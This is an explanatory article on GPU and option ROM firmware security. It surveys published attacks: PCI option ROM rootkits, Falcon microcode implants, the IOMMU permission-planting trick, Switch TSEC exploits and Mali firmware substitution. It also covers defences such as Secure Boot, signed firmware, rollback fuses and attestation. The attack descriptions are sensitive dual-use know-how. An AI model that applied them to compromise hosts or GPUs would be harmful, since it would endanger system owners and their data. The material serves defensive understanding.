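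Hobbyists looked for a firmware signing key in the NVIDIA leak. A participant in the *(omg)vflash* thread wrote that the leak contained details of how NVIDIA's signing worked, and another wondered whether the leaked certificates could sign a VBIOS. But knowing how a signature scheme works is not enough to forge a signature. With the firmware key, the owner of the GTX 1070 Ti could have signed the edited start-up message and passed the check, but the card was still rejecting it 18 months after the breach. A criminal or an intelligence service might keep a stolen key secret, so these failures show only that no usable key had reached the hobbyists who were trying hardest to modify their cards.

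## Can a tampered graphics card infect the computer as it starts?

The computer's CPU runs a graphics card's option ROM, so malicious code there could take control of the computer before the operating system loads. Researchers have built working attacks of this kind, including at least two that used graphics cards. These attacks succeed on computers that run the option ROM without checking its signature, so success depends more on the computer than on the card.

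### Why does the host run code from a card?

A motherboard's firmware has to display a picture before the operating system starts, but its maker cannot include a driver for every graphics card, especially future ones. Each card therefore carries its own start-up driver in its option ROM. *UEFI Validation Option ROM Validation Guidance*, a Microsoft guide for computer makers, lists network adapters and RAID storage controllers as other devices that typically need an option ROM.

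*Implementing and Detecting a PCI Rootkit* (Heasman, 2007) describes how the old BIOS loaded and ran code from PCI devices. The BIOS scanned the PCI bus and read a register on each device to check for an option ROM. If it found one, it gave the ROM an address, looked for a two-byte marker at the beginning and copied the contents into main memory. The CPU then jumped to an instruction near the start of the copy.

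On a graphics card, that code prepared the card and registered itself as the handler for interrupt 10h, the numbered request that software used to draw on the screen. From then on, every such request made the CPU run code from the card.

The BIOS checked that the ROM's identification numbers matched a device in the machine, and for some ROMs also checked a one-byte checksum. Chifflier (2013) points out in *UEFI et bootkits PCI* that these checks only prevented the BIOS from loading the wrong code by mistake.

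UEFI firmware starts a computer in phases, first setting up the CPU and main memory. In the next phase, it finds the PCI devices, maps their option ROMs into memory and runs the drivers inside them. It chooses a disk and starts the operating system's boot loader only after that. The drivers use much the same file format as Windows programs and run with the same unlimited privileges as the firmware. A card can hold an old-style image as well as a UEFI one, and many UEFI computers could run the old-style image through a compatibility module.

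### Heasman's PCI rootkit

John Heasman of the security company NGSSoftware finished the first version of his paper in November 2006. He had already shown how to hide a rootkit in the motherboard's BIOS, but some motherboards had begun to reject unsigned BIOS updates, while he knew of no PCI card that did the same.

An intruder with administrator rights could rewrite many cards' option ROMs from within Windows. Keeping control as Windows started was harder, because the option ROM runs before any part of Windows is in memory, and Windows then changes the CPU's operating mode and replaces much of what the BIOS set up.

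Heasman found a way around this by watching Windows start in an emulator. After its kernel had loaded, Windows briefly put the CPU into a mode for running old 16-bit code so that it could call interrupt 10h. A malicious option ROM could recognise that call and alter the kernel's data in memory. When Windows returned to its normal mode, the CPU would run the attacker's code with the kernel's privileges.

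Heasman also proposed a way to update the rootkit. Option ROMs can contain the software that lets a computer start from a network, and a malicious ROM could use it to download new code before Windows and its firewall were running. In the slides for a related talk, *Firmware Rootkits* (2007), he added that any PCI card could carry this software, so the attacker would not have to alter the network card.

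Heasman built several proof-of-concept rootkits from these techniques and tested them on what he called a popular model of graphics card. He did not name the model or report which techniques each rootkit used, so the paper is good evidence that the attack worked but does not show how many computers were vulnerable to it.

Unlike Jellyfish, Heasman's rootkit used neither the GPU nor VRAM. All of its code ran on the CPU from main memory, where existing rootkit detectors could look for changes to the Windows kernel. Heasman suggested that investigators check for those changes first, then copy the option ROM from both main memory and the card and compare the copies with a clean one from the vendor. He recommended taking both copies because a ROM may discard its start-up code once that code has run.

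If a card's ROM differed from a known good copy, several signs would suggest malice, including references to parts of the Windows kernel, unexplained 32-bit code in what should be a 16-bit program, heavy obfuscation, and handlers for interrupts unrelated to the card's job. A network card, for example, has no obvious reason to take over the video interrupt. The comparison was difficult because most vendors offered only their latest ROM for download, and nobody kept a public collection of known good ones.

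### The same attack under UEFI

UEFI made such code easier to write. Under the old BIOS, an attacker had to work in 16-bit assembly language with about a megabyte of memory. A UEFI driver can be an ordinary C program with access to the firmware's functions for memory, files and networking. Chifflier, who worked at ANSSI, demonstrated this on an ATI FirePro V3800 graphics card.

Chifflier left the card's old-style video BIOS in place, because his test machines would not start without it, and added a malicious UEFI driver. The card had less than 20 KB free, and even an empty UEFI image took up 17 KB. He made room by overwriting the fonts stored in the ROM and noticed no effect on the display.

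The driver waited until the boot loader had put the Linux kernel in memory, then altered a rarely used system call so that any program calling it gained administrator rights. This worked on all the test systems, which were a virtual machine, two laptops and two desktops running the same version of the kernel.

In a second attack, the driver deleted the table that the firmware uses to describe the IOMMU to the operating system. Linux then started without the IOMMU's protection, and the only sign was some missing lines in the start-up log. Every test machine with an IOMMU was vulnerable. The missing table would stop the Xen virtualisation system from starting only if its administrator had made the IOMMU compulsory. A malicious option ROM could therefore remove the main defence against DMA attacks before the operating system could turn it on.

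Demonstrations on Macs used devices other than graphics cards. In *De Mysteriis Dom Jobsivs*, Loukas K (2012), better known as Snare, put a malicious driver in the option ROM of Apple's Thunderbolt-to-Ethernet adapter. A Mac that started with the adapter plugged in ran the driver, which altered the operating system's kernel. Apple's firmware password did not prevent this. Snare noted that the video cards in iMacs and some MacBook Pros also had option ROMs, but did not attack them.

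Trammell Hudson's Thunderstrike, presented in December 2014, used the same kind of adapter to make a more lasting change. According to Goodin (2015), Hudson discovered that Macs also loaded option ROMs when starting in recovery mode, and used this to replace Apple's firmware on the motherboard. After that, the adapter was no longer needed. In slides for a follow-up talk, *Thunderstrike 2 Sith Strike*, Hudson (2015) complained that Apple still ran every option ROM unconditionally, eight years after Heasman's paper.

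### How does Secure Boot check an option ROM?

UEFI Secure Boot gives the motherboard's firmware a list of certificates and file hashes to trust, called the db, and a list to reject, called the dbx. The firmware runs a driver from an option ROM only if it finds a signature trusted under the db and not rejected under the dbx. Otherwise, a screen connected to that card may stay black until the operating system loads its own driver. Microsoft requires this signature check on computers certified for Windows.

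The firmware skips the signature check if Secure Boot is off. Old-style option ROMs cannot carry a suitable signature, so a computer that runs them through the compatibility module cannot verify them. UEFI firmware must disable that module when Secure Boot is on, so an attack that depends on interrupt 10h, like Heasman's, should then fail.

Some early firmware skipped the check even with Secure Boot on. Most manufacturers build their firmware from EDK II, an open-source project. Its developers set it to run all option ROMs by default because signed ones did not exist when they were writing its Secure Boot code. Manan and colleagues found that default still in place in August 2013. A manufacturer that wanted the check had to change the setting.

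As a simple test, they recommended emptying the db on a test machine and starting it with a screen attached to an add-in graphics card. If a picture appeared before the operating system loaded, the firmware was not checking the card's code.

The signature that Secure Boot checks is separate from the GPU vendor's signature on the VBIOS and uses a different key. For most cards, Microsoft signs the UEFI driver and the motherboard checks it, to protect the host's CPU. Passing one check does not help with the other. In 2023, an RTX 3080 owner failed to install a newer UEFI display driver even though it probably had a valid Microsoft signature.

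The reverse can happen on AMD's Polaris cards. Microsoft's signature covers only the UEFI driver, not the whole option ROM or the rest of the VBIOS, so a miner's edits to the memory timings should leave the signature valid. If someone altered the driver instead, the GPU would probably not reject the change, since it never runs that code. A second-hand buyer's only protection would be the host's signature check.

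### What changed when the 2011 certificate expired?

For more than a decade, most computers relied on a single Microsoft certificate from 2011 to verify other companies' option ROMs and boot loaders. It expired on 27 June 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) says that two certificates from 2023 replace it, one for boot loaders and other UEFI programs and one only for option ROMs. An organisation can now trust graphics cards' option ROMs without also trusting every third-party boot loader that Microsoft has signed.

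Cards already in use kept working after the 2011 certificate expired. Pratishtha (2025) had told hardware makers in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* that existing signatures would remain valid on any computer that still had that certificate in its db. Four days after the expiry, a Microsoft engineer confirmed this to someone worried about older NVIDIA and AMD cards, in an online question session run by Poulsen (2026).

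ASUS's *Windows Secure Boot Certificate Expiration and Update Guidelines*, however, warns that firmware might block some option ROMs signed only with the 2011 certificate, leaving a black screen. Both accounts can be true if ASUS meant computers that lack the 2011 certificate because the manufacturer left it out or an administrator removed it.

A new card in an old computer is more likely to cause trouble. From October 2025 until the old certificate expired, Microsoft returned two signed copies of each option ROM it approved, one for each certificate. It asked companies to keep supplying both, but not all did. NVIDIA (2025) announced that firmware for its ConnectX-6 Dx network cards would carry only the 2023 signature from February 2026. A server with Secure Boot on needs the new certificate to load that firmware's option ROM.

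Administrators therefore had to make sure the new option ROM certificate was in each computer's db before installing newly signed cards or firmware. Windows adds it automatically on many machines, using a scheduled task. According to Microsoft's deployment instructions, the task does this only if the computer already has the 2011 certificate for third-party code, so the update does not make a computer trust such code if it didn't before.

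Server manufacturers such as Supermicro also released BIOS updates to prepare for the change. In a reply to Pratishtha's post, a Microsoft engineer advised manufacturers to let the operating system update the db. If a firmware update changes the db unexpectedly, the measured-boot record also changes, and BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, may require a recovery key.

### How reliable is the host's check?

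Computers kept accepting old option ROMs, as well as old boot files with known security flaws, because the firmware did not treat expired certificates as revoked.

Attackers have used such files in a bootkit, malware that runs before the operating system. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports Kaspersky's analysis of BlackX, which targeted diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan early in 2026. The attackers, suspected to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, gained administrator rights and then exploited a flaw in Windows boot software that Microsoft had patched years earlier.

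The patch had not been enough, because the vulnerable files still had valid signatures. To block them, administrators had to add the certificate behind those signatures to the dbx by hand, and many had not. The certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but Kaspersky's researchers noted that the files would still load unless the certificate was in the dbx.

NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes revocation as the remedy for signed software that turns out to be vulnerable or malicious. The revocation was available to BlackX's victims, but they had not applied it. The published account does not mention graphics cards, but a signed option ROM with a serious flaw would pose the same problem, because it would pass Secure Boot on every computer that had not received the revocation. A vendor might also hesitate to revoke it, since that could leave the card's legitimate owners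 with a black screen at start-up.

Secure Boot also depends on the code that implements it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at both companies independently found a bug in EDK II's network-boot driver. Baran (2026), in *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers*, explains that the driver copied error messages from the network into a 504-byte space without properly checking their length. An attacker who could reach a computer during a network boot could send a longer message and overwrite the memory after that space. Crashing the computer this way was easy, but running code on it required knowing its exact firmware version.

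With Secure Boot still on, Google's researchers ran code that altered the signature checks in memory, and they started an unsigned operating system. EDK II's maintainers disclosed the bug in October 2026, and on 1 December manufacturers were still releasing fixes for individual models.

The firmware normally processes the graphics card's option ROM before network booting begins, so this attack would probably come too late to get a malicious ROM accepted during the same start-up. But it would give the attacker unlimited privileges on the host, which they could use to try to rewrite the card's flash. Data centres are particularly exposed because they often install and rebuild servers over the network.

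### Do servers without displays load the GPU's option ROM?

Servers often do not need to run a graphics card's option ROM, the startup code stored on the card. A server's basic screen output usually comes from a small graphics chip on the motherboard, and a GPU installed only for computing plays no part in starting the operating system. Manan and colleagues wrote that UEFI firmware runs option ROMs only for devices in the boot path, meaning those it needs to start the computer. By their account, a server would skip the option ROM on a GPU used only for computing.

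This assumption may not hold for every server. According to the same guide, the firmware also loads any UEFI drivers it finds in option ROMs, and the Macs that Snare tested ran the driver stored in an Ethernet adapter while starting from their own disks. The guide was written for Windows Server 2012 and does not cover computing GPUs. Whether a server runs such drivers depends on its firmware and settings, and many server boards let an administrator turn off option ROMs for individual slots.

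Turning off the GPU's option ROM would keep malicious code in that ROM from running on the host, and a server that never uses the card for display would lose nothing. But the GPU's own control processors would still run the other firmware in the same flash chip.

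## Can an attacker run code on the GPU's internal control processors?

Researchers have replaced the control processors' firmware on older NVIDIA cards and on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. Newer NVIDIA and AMD GPUs verify the firmware before running it, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the check or in firmware that the vendor has already signed.

These small processors have broad control over the GPU. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes the GSP as initializing and configuring the GPU and managing its resources. Other control processors manage power, run the display, decode video or switch the GPU from one program to another. On NVIDIA chips that enforce security levels, code at the highest level can access almost everything on the chip, according to Linux kernel documentation.

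Code on a control processor is also harder to find than a GPU kernel. A GPU kernel has a parent process on the CPU, its instructions are in VRAM, and NVIDIA's debugger can attach to it. Zhu and colleagues put malicious code on a Falcon and then searched every region of the GPU that the CPU could read as memory. Neither this search nor a tool for copying VRAM found the code, because it was in the Falcon's internal memory. The CPU can instruct a Falcon to copy that memory out, but the researchers knew of no security tool that did so.

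### The 2017 attacks on NVIDIA cards

Zhu and colleagues built two attacks, one on NVIDIA's driver and one on the firmware of a Falcon control processor, which they called microcode. Both require an attacker who can briefly load a module into the Linux kernel. Such an attacker could install an ordinary rootkit instead, but tools for detecting those already existed, and the researchers knew of none for detecting GPU malware.

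In the driver attack, the module alters NVIDIA's running driver in main memory, then unloads itself. The driver works normally until an unprivileged program makes a particular series of faulty requests. The driver then skips its permission check and lets that program's GPU kernel access any page of main memory. The researchers wrote one GPU kernel that gave a chosen process administrator rights and another that changed a running program's read-only code.

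The 2013 keylogger needed a process running on the CPU the whole time, whereas this attack needs one only when the intruder wants to use it. The altered driver code exists only in main memory, so a reboot removes it. A tool that checks the kernel's code might find it before then, unless the intruder has already restored the original.

The microcode attack does not need an altered driver. The researchers chose the Falcon that coordinates switching between programs on a Tesla C2075, an NVIDIA Fermi-generation computing card. They added 4 KB of malicious code to the 3 KB of firmware that the open-source Nouveau driver loads. The Falcon had room for 16 KB.

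The added malicious code checked VRAM for a signal. An unprivileged program sent the signal by filling 3 GB of VRAM with copies of a random-looking string. The malicious code read only five locations, 1 GB apart, but at least one was very likely to contain the string, and the code detected the signal in all ten trials. It then used DMA to give administrator rights to a running command shell.

The Falcon ran at only 270 MHz and also had to do its normal work, so added code that took too long slowed down 3D graphics or locked up the GPU. The researchers divided the added code's work into short steps, which restored the normal frame rate in a simple graphics test. They ran the complete attack only with Nouveau's firmware. With NVIDIA's own firmware, they confirmed that they could insert simple pieces of code but did not build the rest of the attack.

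This code can outlast the process that installed it. However, the attack did not change the card's flash, and the driver loads a fresh copy of the firmware whenever the GPU starts, so a reboot ends the attack unless the intruder has also left something on the host to repeat it.

Zhu and colleagues believed theirs was the first attack to use the processors embedded in a GPU. They write that Triulzi had earlier modified the GPU's firmware, mainly so that the graphics card could exchange packets directly with a network card. That suggests Triulzi did more than start a program in VRAM, but it doesn't establish whether the modified firmware was stored in flash.

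### Did the IOMMU stop these attacks?

Whether the IOMMU blocked the GPU's access to main memory depended on which of four Linux settings the computer used.

| Linux IOMMU setting | What happens when the driver withdraws a permission | Did the attacks work? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | There are no permissions to withdraw | Yes |
| Pass-through | The IOMMU does not check the device's requests | Yes |
| Deferred | Linux empties the whole permission cache within 10 milliseconds | No |
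| Strict | Linux immediately removes that one permission from the cache | Yes, using a planted permission |

The researchers got around the strict setting, which experts had considered the safest because it leaves no delay. They wrote a malicious permission directly into the IOMMU's table, used it once so that the IOMMU cached it, and then erased it from the table. Linux had no record of the permission, so it never removed the cached copy. The deferred setting blocked this attack because it regularly emptied the whole cache.

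Linux used the deferred setting by default when the IOMMU was on. An intruder with kernel access could change a single variable to switch to the strict setting, which looks safer but was more vulnerable to this attack.

The researchers tested this on a machine with an Intel IOMMU running Linux 3.16. Network traffic eventually pushed the planted permission out of the cache, which the network card also used. With web radio playing, the permission was still usable after an hour, and reading the page once an hour kept it usable for ten hours. During a 480p web video, the researchers had to read the page every minute to keep the permission. A 720p video pushed it out even with a read every minute.

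### What did signed microcode change?

The Fermi card ran whatever microcode the driver gave it. Starting with Maxwell, NVIDIA's chips required signed microcode for privileged functions and blocked changes to the code after it had loaded. Zhu and colleagues expected these restrictions to complicate or prevent their microcode attack.

Newer Falcons can still run unsigned code, but with restrictions. Comments in the Linux driver, in Google's copy of the source, describe two security levels below heavy-secure, which is the highest:

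- Non-secure code can be unsigned and has no privileges.
- Light-secure code has some privileges and starts only after heavy-secure code has verified its signature.

An attacker could therefore load unsigned code onto some Falcons but do little with it. The 2017 attack relied on access to physical memory, and most Falcons on Pascal cards did not allow unsigned code to access it. Zhu and colleagues noted that a few still did, but left the security of those Falcons for later research.

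The GSP's regular firmware does not have full privileges either. According to Linux kernel documentation, it runs at the light-secure level on Ampere cards. An attacker who took over the GSP would control much of the GPU's normal operation but still could not access the VRAM region NVIDIA reserves for heavy-secure code.

Signing does not stop the 2017 driver attack, because that attack alters software on the CPU. Stopping it requires defences on the host, such as restrictions on loading kernel modules.

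### How did hackers defeat a Falcon on the Nintendo Switch?

The best-documented defeat of a Falcon's secure mode was on the Nintendo Switch, a games console that uses NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. Hackers found a bug in the recovery mode of the chip's boot ROM that let them run their own code as the console started. MITRE's *TID-220* uses this bug as an example of a root of trust that nobody can patch, because the faulty code is permanently built into the chip.

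Nintendo responded by giving TSEC, a Falcon-family security processor, a larger part in starting the console. vbe0201 explains in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that TSEC used secrets in the hardware to decrypt and authenticate the next stage of start-up. Hackers who controlled the CPU did not have those secrets, so they targeted TSEC.

*Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) reports using return-oriented programming to run code in the processor's high-security mode. When a program calls a function, the processor stores the address to return to afterwards. An attacker who can overwrite these addresses can make the processor run short pieces of the existing program in a different order. Because the attacker adds no instructions, checking the program's signature when it loads doesn't prevent the attack.

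*Je Ne Sais Quoi* (Hexkyz and SciresM, 2021) is a first-hand account of the Falcon work, which began in 2018. A follow-up, *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, explains that their attacks gave full use of the processor's cryptographic hardware without revealing the keys inside it. The follow-up's author had also extracted the root keys, but had not written about it until then.

If a chip checks signatures with a secret key that can also create them, an attacker who controls the cryptographic hardware can have the chip sign malicious code without needing a copy of the key. An RSA check, like the one that Linux kernel documentation describes for FWSEC on Ampere cards, avoids this problem because the chip needs only the public key, which cannot create signatures.

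### What did NVIDIA disclose about its GPUs in 2021?

In November 2021, NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in the internal microcontroller of its GPUs and Tegra chips. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, one of them, CVE-2021-23201, may allow a user with elevated privileges to "generate valid microcode" by loading and exploiting vulnerable microcode.

This closely resembles the Switch attack. The attacker exploits a bug in a genuine program that the chip accepts, which lets them get the chip to accept their own microcode too. The public record appeared on 20 November, the day after Hexkyz and SciresM published their account.

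INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23201* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and lists the GeForce GTX 950 and 960 among the affected products. The flaw could lead to information disclosure, data corruption and denial of service. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23219* (2021) covers another of the flaws and lists data-centre systems as affected, including the DGX-1 with P100 and V100 GPUs, the DGX-2 and the DGX Station A100. Its severity is only 4.1 because it exposes protected information but does not let an attacker create microcode.

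CVE-2021-23201 matters for persistence because valid microcode would still be valid after a reboot. A program on the host could reload it each time, or an attacker might try to store it in the VBIOS. Storing it there would be harder because the rest of the VBIOS would still have to pass its own checks. In 2023, hobbyists were still failing to install edited VBIOS images on a GTX 1070 Ti. Neither NVIDIA's disclosure nor the Switch research describes an implant in a graphics card's flash.

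NVIDIA has since replaced the Falcon design with its own version of RISC-V, an open processor design. Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* summarises a 2025 talk by NVIDIA staff about the new processors. The processors include hardware that checks whether a program is following a permitted path, which directly defends against return-oriented programming. They also protect against glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it skip a check. NVIDIA formally verified the small kernel that keeps programs on the processor apart, but the proof does not cover every program running on top of it.

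### Replacing the firmware on Arm's Mali GPUs

Many current GPUs made by other companies do not verify their firmware. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied the microcontroller that schedules work and allocates resources in Arm's Mali GPUs. The driver on the host loads the microcontroller's firmware from a file. An attacker who controlled the operating system's kernel could replace that firmware, and the GPU would run it.

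The researchers were interested in trusted execution environments, which are meant to protect a program's data even from the operating system. Several designs for Arm devices keep the data encrypted while it passes through the driver, then decrypt it in memory that only the GPU and trusted software can access. These designs trust the microcontroller because they treat it as part of the GPU.

Lu and colleagues first had their altered firmware write a recognisable number to ordinary memory, which confirmed that it was running. It then wrote the same number to protected memory without being blocked. In the full attack, the firmware waited for a protected task, let the trusted software decrypt the data, and read the result.

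Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, puts the rate of theft at more than 40 MB per second, fast enough to copy a 4 GB AI model in about 100 seconds. The attacker could also change a model's answers, such as how it classifies an image, while everything else appeared normal.

The attack left nothing in permanent storage on the GPU, and the firmware has to load again whenever the GPU starts. A malicious file on the host's disk could therefore bring the attack back after each reboot, but reinstalling a clean system would remove it.

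A trusted execution environment could verify the firmware itself, but Lu and colleagues point out that it would then have to trust much more software. They estimate the firmware-related code at 60,000 lines, compared with 5,000 for one of the small protection systems they studied. They also found that some device makers put their firmware on GitHub, where a developer could be tricked into downloading a malicious copy.

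### How much would FAARM's signature check cost?

FAARM would move the firmware check into the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor would verify the vendor's signature, reject any version that isn't newer than the last one it accepted, copy the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and lock that memory. Without the lock, an attacker could wait for genuine firmware to pass the check and replace it before the GPU ran it.

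Over 100 runs, Hasan measured an average of 1.34 milliseconds for verification and 0.22 milliseconds for locking, or 1.56 milliseconds in total. That would add about 1.6% to a GPU startup time of 100 milliseconds. In the tests, FAARM blocked every attempt to load altered or outdated firmware.

The measurements come from a software simulation in Google Colab, an online programming service, with ordinary files in place of the secure storage. They confirm that checking a signature is quick, but don't show how long FAARM would take on a phone or whether a real Mali GPU would enforce the lock. Hasan acknowledges that the design needs testing on hardware and that a software-only lock could not fully prevent tampering during a power cycle.

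FAARM would stop an attacker from substituting firmware, as in MOLE, but would not remove bugs from firmware that Arm had signed. The Android security team and Arm found and fixed such bugs when they jointly reviewed the Mali software and firmware, according to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025).

Trusted firmware can also depend on untrusted data. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45198* describes a GPU whose firmware followed a memory address that the ordinary operating system could change. An attacker who controlled the operating system could corrupt the firmware's data without replacing the firmware, so verifying the firmware file would not have prevented the attack.

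### Does MOLE apply to data-centre GPUs?

Lu and colleagues' comparison in the MOLE paper does not support applying the attack directly to NVIDIA's or AMD's chips, although Hasan writes that the weakness affects cloud accelerators as well as phones. Lu and colleagues describe a separate NVIDIA processor that verifies firmware, and say AMD does not allow modified firmware on the Micro Engine Scheduler, its equivalent of the GSP.

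As with a Mali, the driver for an NVIDIA data-centre GPU sends the GSP its firmware from the host's disk, and the GSP has access that an ordinary program lacks. But the GPU would check a replacement file, so swapping the firmware would not be enough. An attacker would need a flaw like the ones in the Switch's TSEC, which takes much more work to find than an unprotected file.

Outsiders have trouble judging how likely such flaws are. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines the system that protects data on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and says the lack of detailed public information seriously hinders security research. A shortage of published attacks on the GSP may therefore be partly because few people can study it.

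*GPUBreach* investigates whether an attacker running ordinary CUDA code could use Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, to reach other programs' VRAM and then the host's kernel. It treats the GSP's firmware as trusted and does not try to replace it. But a route from CUDA code to the host's kernel would give an attacker the privileges that the 2017 attacks and MOLE needed at the start.

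### Published flaws in data-centre firmware

NVIDIA has disclosed at least two flaws in the VBIOSes of its recent data-centre GPUs. NVD's *CVE-2024-0141* describes one in Hopper HGX systems, which put eight GPUs on one board. A tenant (a customer given use of a GPU) could write to an unsupported location and put the GPU into a bad state, with denial of service as the stated consequence. GCVE (2025) records no known exploitation as of March 2025, when NVIDIA published the flaw.

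The other flaw is a VBIOS misconfiguration in HGX and DGX systems that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025). It sounds more dangerous because debugging functions often give engineers control that a finished product should withhold, but the official description again mentions only denial of service, and the flaw's severity score is 4.2. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists Hopper firmware up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell firmware up to 1.2.0 as affected.

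Both flaws were in firmware that NVIDIA had supplied, so signature checks would not have blocked them. Neither is described as letting an attacker run their own code or alter the flash.

In May, AMD (2026) disclosed a memory error that it said could let an attacker run arbitrary code. The error is in AMD's secure processor, which checks the firmware for the GPU's other control processors, and AMD rated its severity at 8.8. CIRCL (2026) lists two data-centre GPUs, the Instinct MI210 and MI250, as affected, and version 7.0 of AMD's ROCm software as the fix.

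In February, AMD (2026) disclosed that a privileged attacker could send malformed messages to the processor that manages power, possibly leading to code execution. In an earlier bulletin, AMD (2025) described how a privileged attacker could tamper with memory reserved for the secure processor.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026) describes a flaw in the firmware of AMD's MI210, MI300X and MI325X GPUs. The firmware did not properly clear shared registers, so when virtual machines shared a GPU, an administrator of one could access resources that another was using. The flaw's severity score was only 4.6, and the description does not mention running code on a control processor.

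AMD's warnings describe what an attacker might achieve, not what anyone has publicly demonstrated. AMD does not mention malicious code surviving a reset. Such code on the secure processor could be especially harmful while it ran, because it might approve unsigned firmware for the rest of the GPU. However, the processor would normally reload its own firmware at the next start.

### Could code on a control processor write itself to flash?

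An attacker who already controlled a sufficiently privileged processor might be able to skip the usual check before writing a new VBIOS. On a card with secure boot, that would not be enough to make the code persist, because the boot ROM, which would not be running the attacker's code, would verify the stored firmware at the next start.

The attacker would need a way past that second check. They could use microcode that the chip accepts as valid, as in NVIDIA's 2021 disclosure. They could also store data in an unsigned part of the flash, where it would exploit a bug in the signed firmware each time the card starts. The GTX 1050 Ti owner who changed two unprotected bytes showed that at least one Pascal card has such areas, but not that the firmware uses them in a way an attacker could exploit.

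## What does a data-centre GPU check when it starts, and what can it prove?

An attacker who wants to leave code in a data-centre GPU's flash has to get it past every check the GPU makes at startup. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, these checks begin with code fixed in the chip and end with the firmware the driver sends from the host's disk. The GPU can also produce an attestation report, which lets a customer check the firmware without trusting the host.

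NVIDIA built this attestation for confidential computing, which aims to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that owns the server. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's operating system cannot read it. Hopper's H100 was the first GPU that could work with such a machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, assumes an attacker who controls the host's operating system and can write a new VBIOS to the card.

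### From the boot ROM to the driver's firmware

Some boards carry a security chip separate from the GPU, called an external root of trust. According to a reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this chip controls the card's flash and any updates to it. The chip starts first and authenticates the firmware for the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the security processor inside the GPU. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates it again, so an attacker who got past the external chip would still face a check inside the GPU.

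Once the FSP is running, the driver sends it a request to start the GSP, whose firmware has two parts. The FSP copies the first part from main memory and verifies its RSA signature. The first part then copies the second, which does the GSP's everyday work, into VRAM and verifies it before starting it. Linux kernel documentation describes the same order.

According to Gu and colleagues, each stage copies the firmware before checking it. The copy matters because a hostile host can change its own memory at any time, including just after a check. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

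NVIDIA writes on its developer blog that it introduced firmware authentication with the Volta-generation V100, added firmware revocation and other protections over the Turing and Ampere generations, and added measured boot with Hopper. It describes the V100's check as AES authentication, in which the secret key used to check firmware can also create valid authentication codes. Hopper's RSA check of the GSP firmware avoids that weakness.

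### What does the GPU verify, and what does it only measure?

According to NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on the H100, the company signs all the GPU's firmware, and the GPU verifies it before running it. Someone has to examine the measurements to find out which signed version loaded and with what settings.

| Item | Where it comes from | What checks its signature | In the GPU's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
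| Firmware in flash (VBIOS) | The card | External chip, if fitted; the boot ROM also checks the FSP's firmware | Yes |
| GSP firmware | Driver package on the host's disk | FSP, then the first part of the GSP firmware | Yes |
| Fuses and selected settings | The GPU | Nothing | Yes |
| NVIDIA's driver | The host's disk | The operating system, if set up to do so | No |
| GPU kernels | Any application | Nothing | No |

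The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of something the GPU measured, such as a piece of firmware or part of its configuration. Hashing every register and all of VRAM would be impractical, so NVIDIA measures selected important registers. Gu and colleagues do not list the individual records, so it is unclear from their account whether any record covers the option ROM.

A measurement can reveal a problem that a signature check misses. The H100 has a developer mode that keeps its performance counters on, which could leak information about a customer's work. The firmware is genuine in this mode, so its signature is valid, but the measurements in the GPU's attestation report show that the mode is on.

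The "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, according to a reply in another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A user there had loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module and was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. The customer has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation of the confidential virtual machine. Without that check, an altered driver like the one in Zhu and colleagues' 2017 attack could go unnoticed even when all the GPU's measurements were correct.

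### How does a GPU refuse an old signed version?

An old firmware release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone won't reject it. Gupta (2025), in a conference presentation on device security in general, describes giving firmware a security version number and checking it against fuses in the chip. The manufacturer or the device can blow a fuse, but nobody can restore it.

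Suppose the fuses record 3 as the lowest acceptable release number. The device will not run release 2, even though its signature is valid. If release 4 fixes a serious flaw, the device can raise the minimum to 4 after the update, and it will never run release 3 again. Unlike the version checks that OMGVflash removed, this check is in the device, so a modified flashing program cannot remove it.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, requires components to have a way to revoke firmware that their makers have signed. Nertney and Mandakolathur list rollback among the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential mode should resist, but they do not explain how the GPU detects an old version.

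NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists returning from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" on HGX Hopper systems that use these security features. The unsafe debugging setting that NVIDIA disclosed as CVE-2025-23301 affected Hopper firmware up to 1.7.1, so this restriction would keep updated systems from returning to the flawed versions. But NVIDIA does not give that as the reason, and "not supported" could mean either that the GPU refuses the older firmware or that NVIDIA does not promise it will work.

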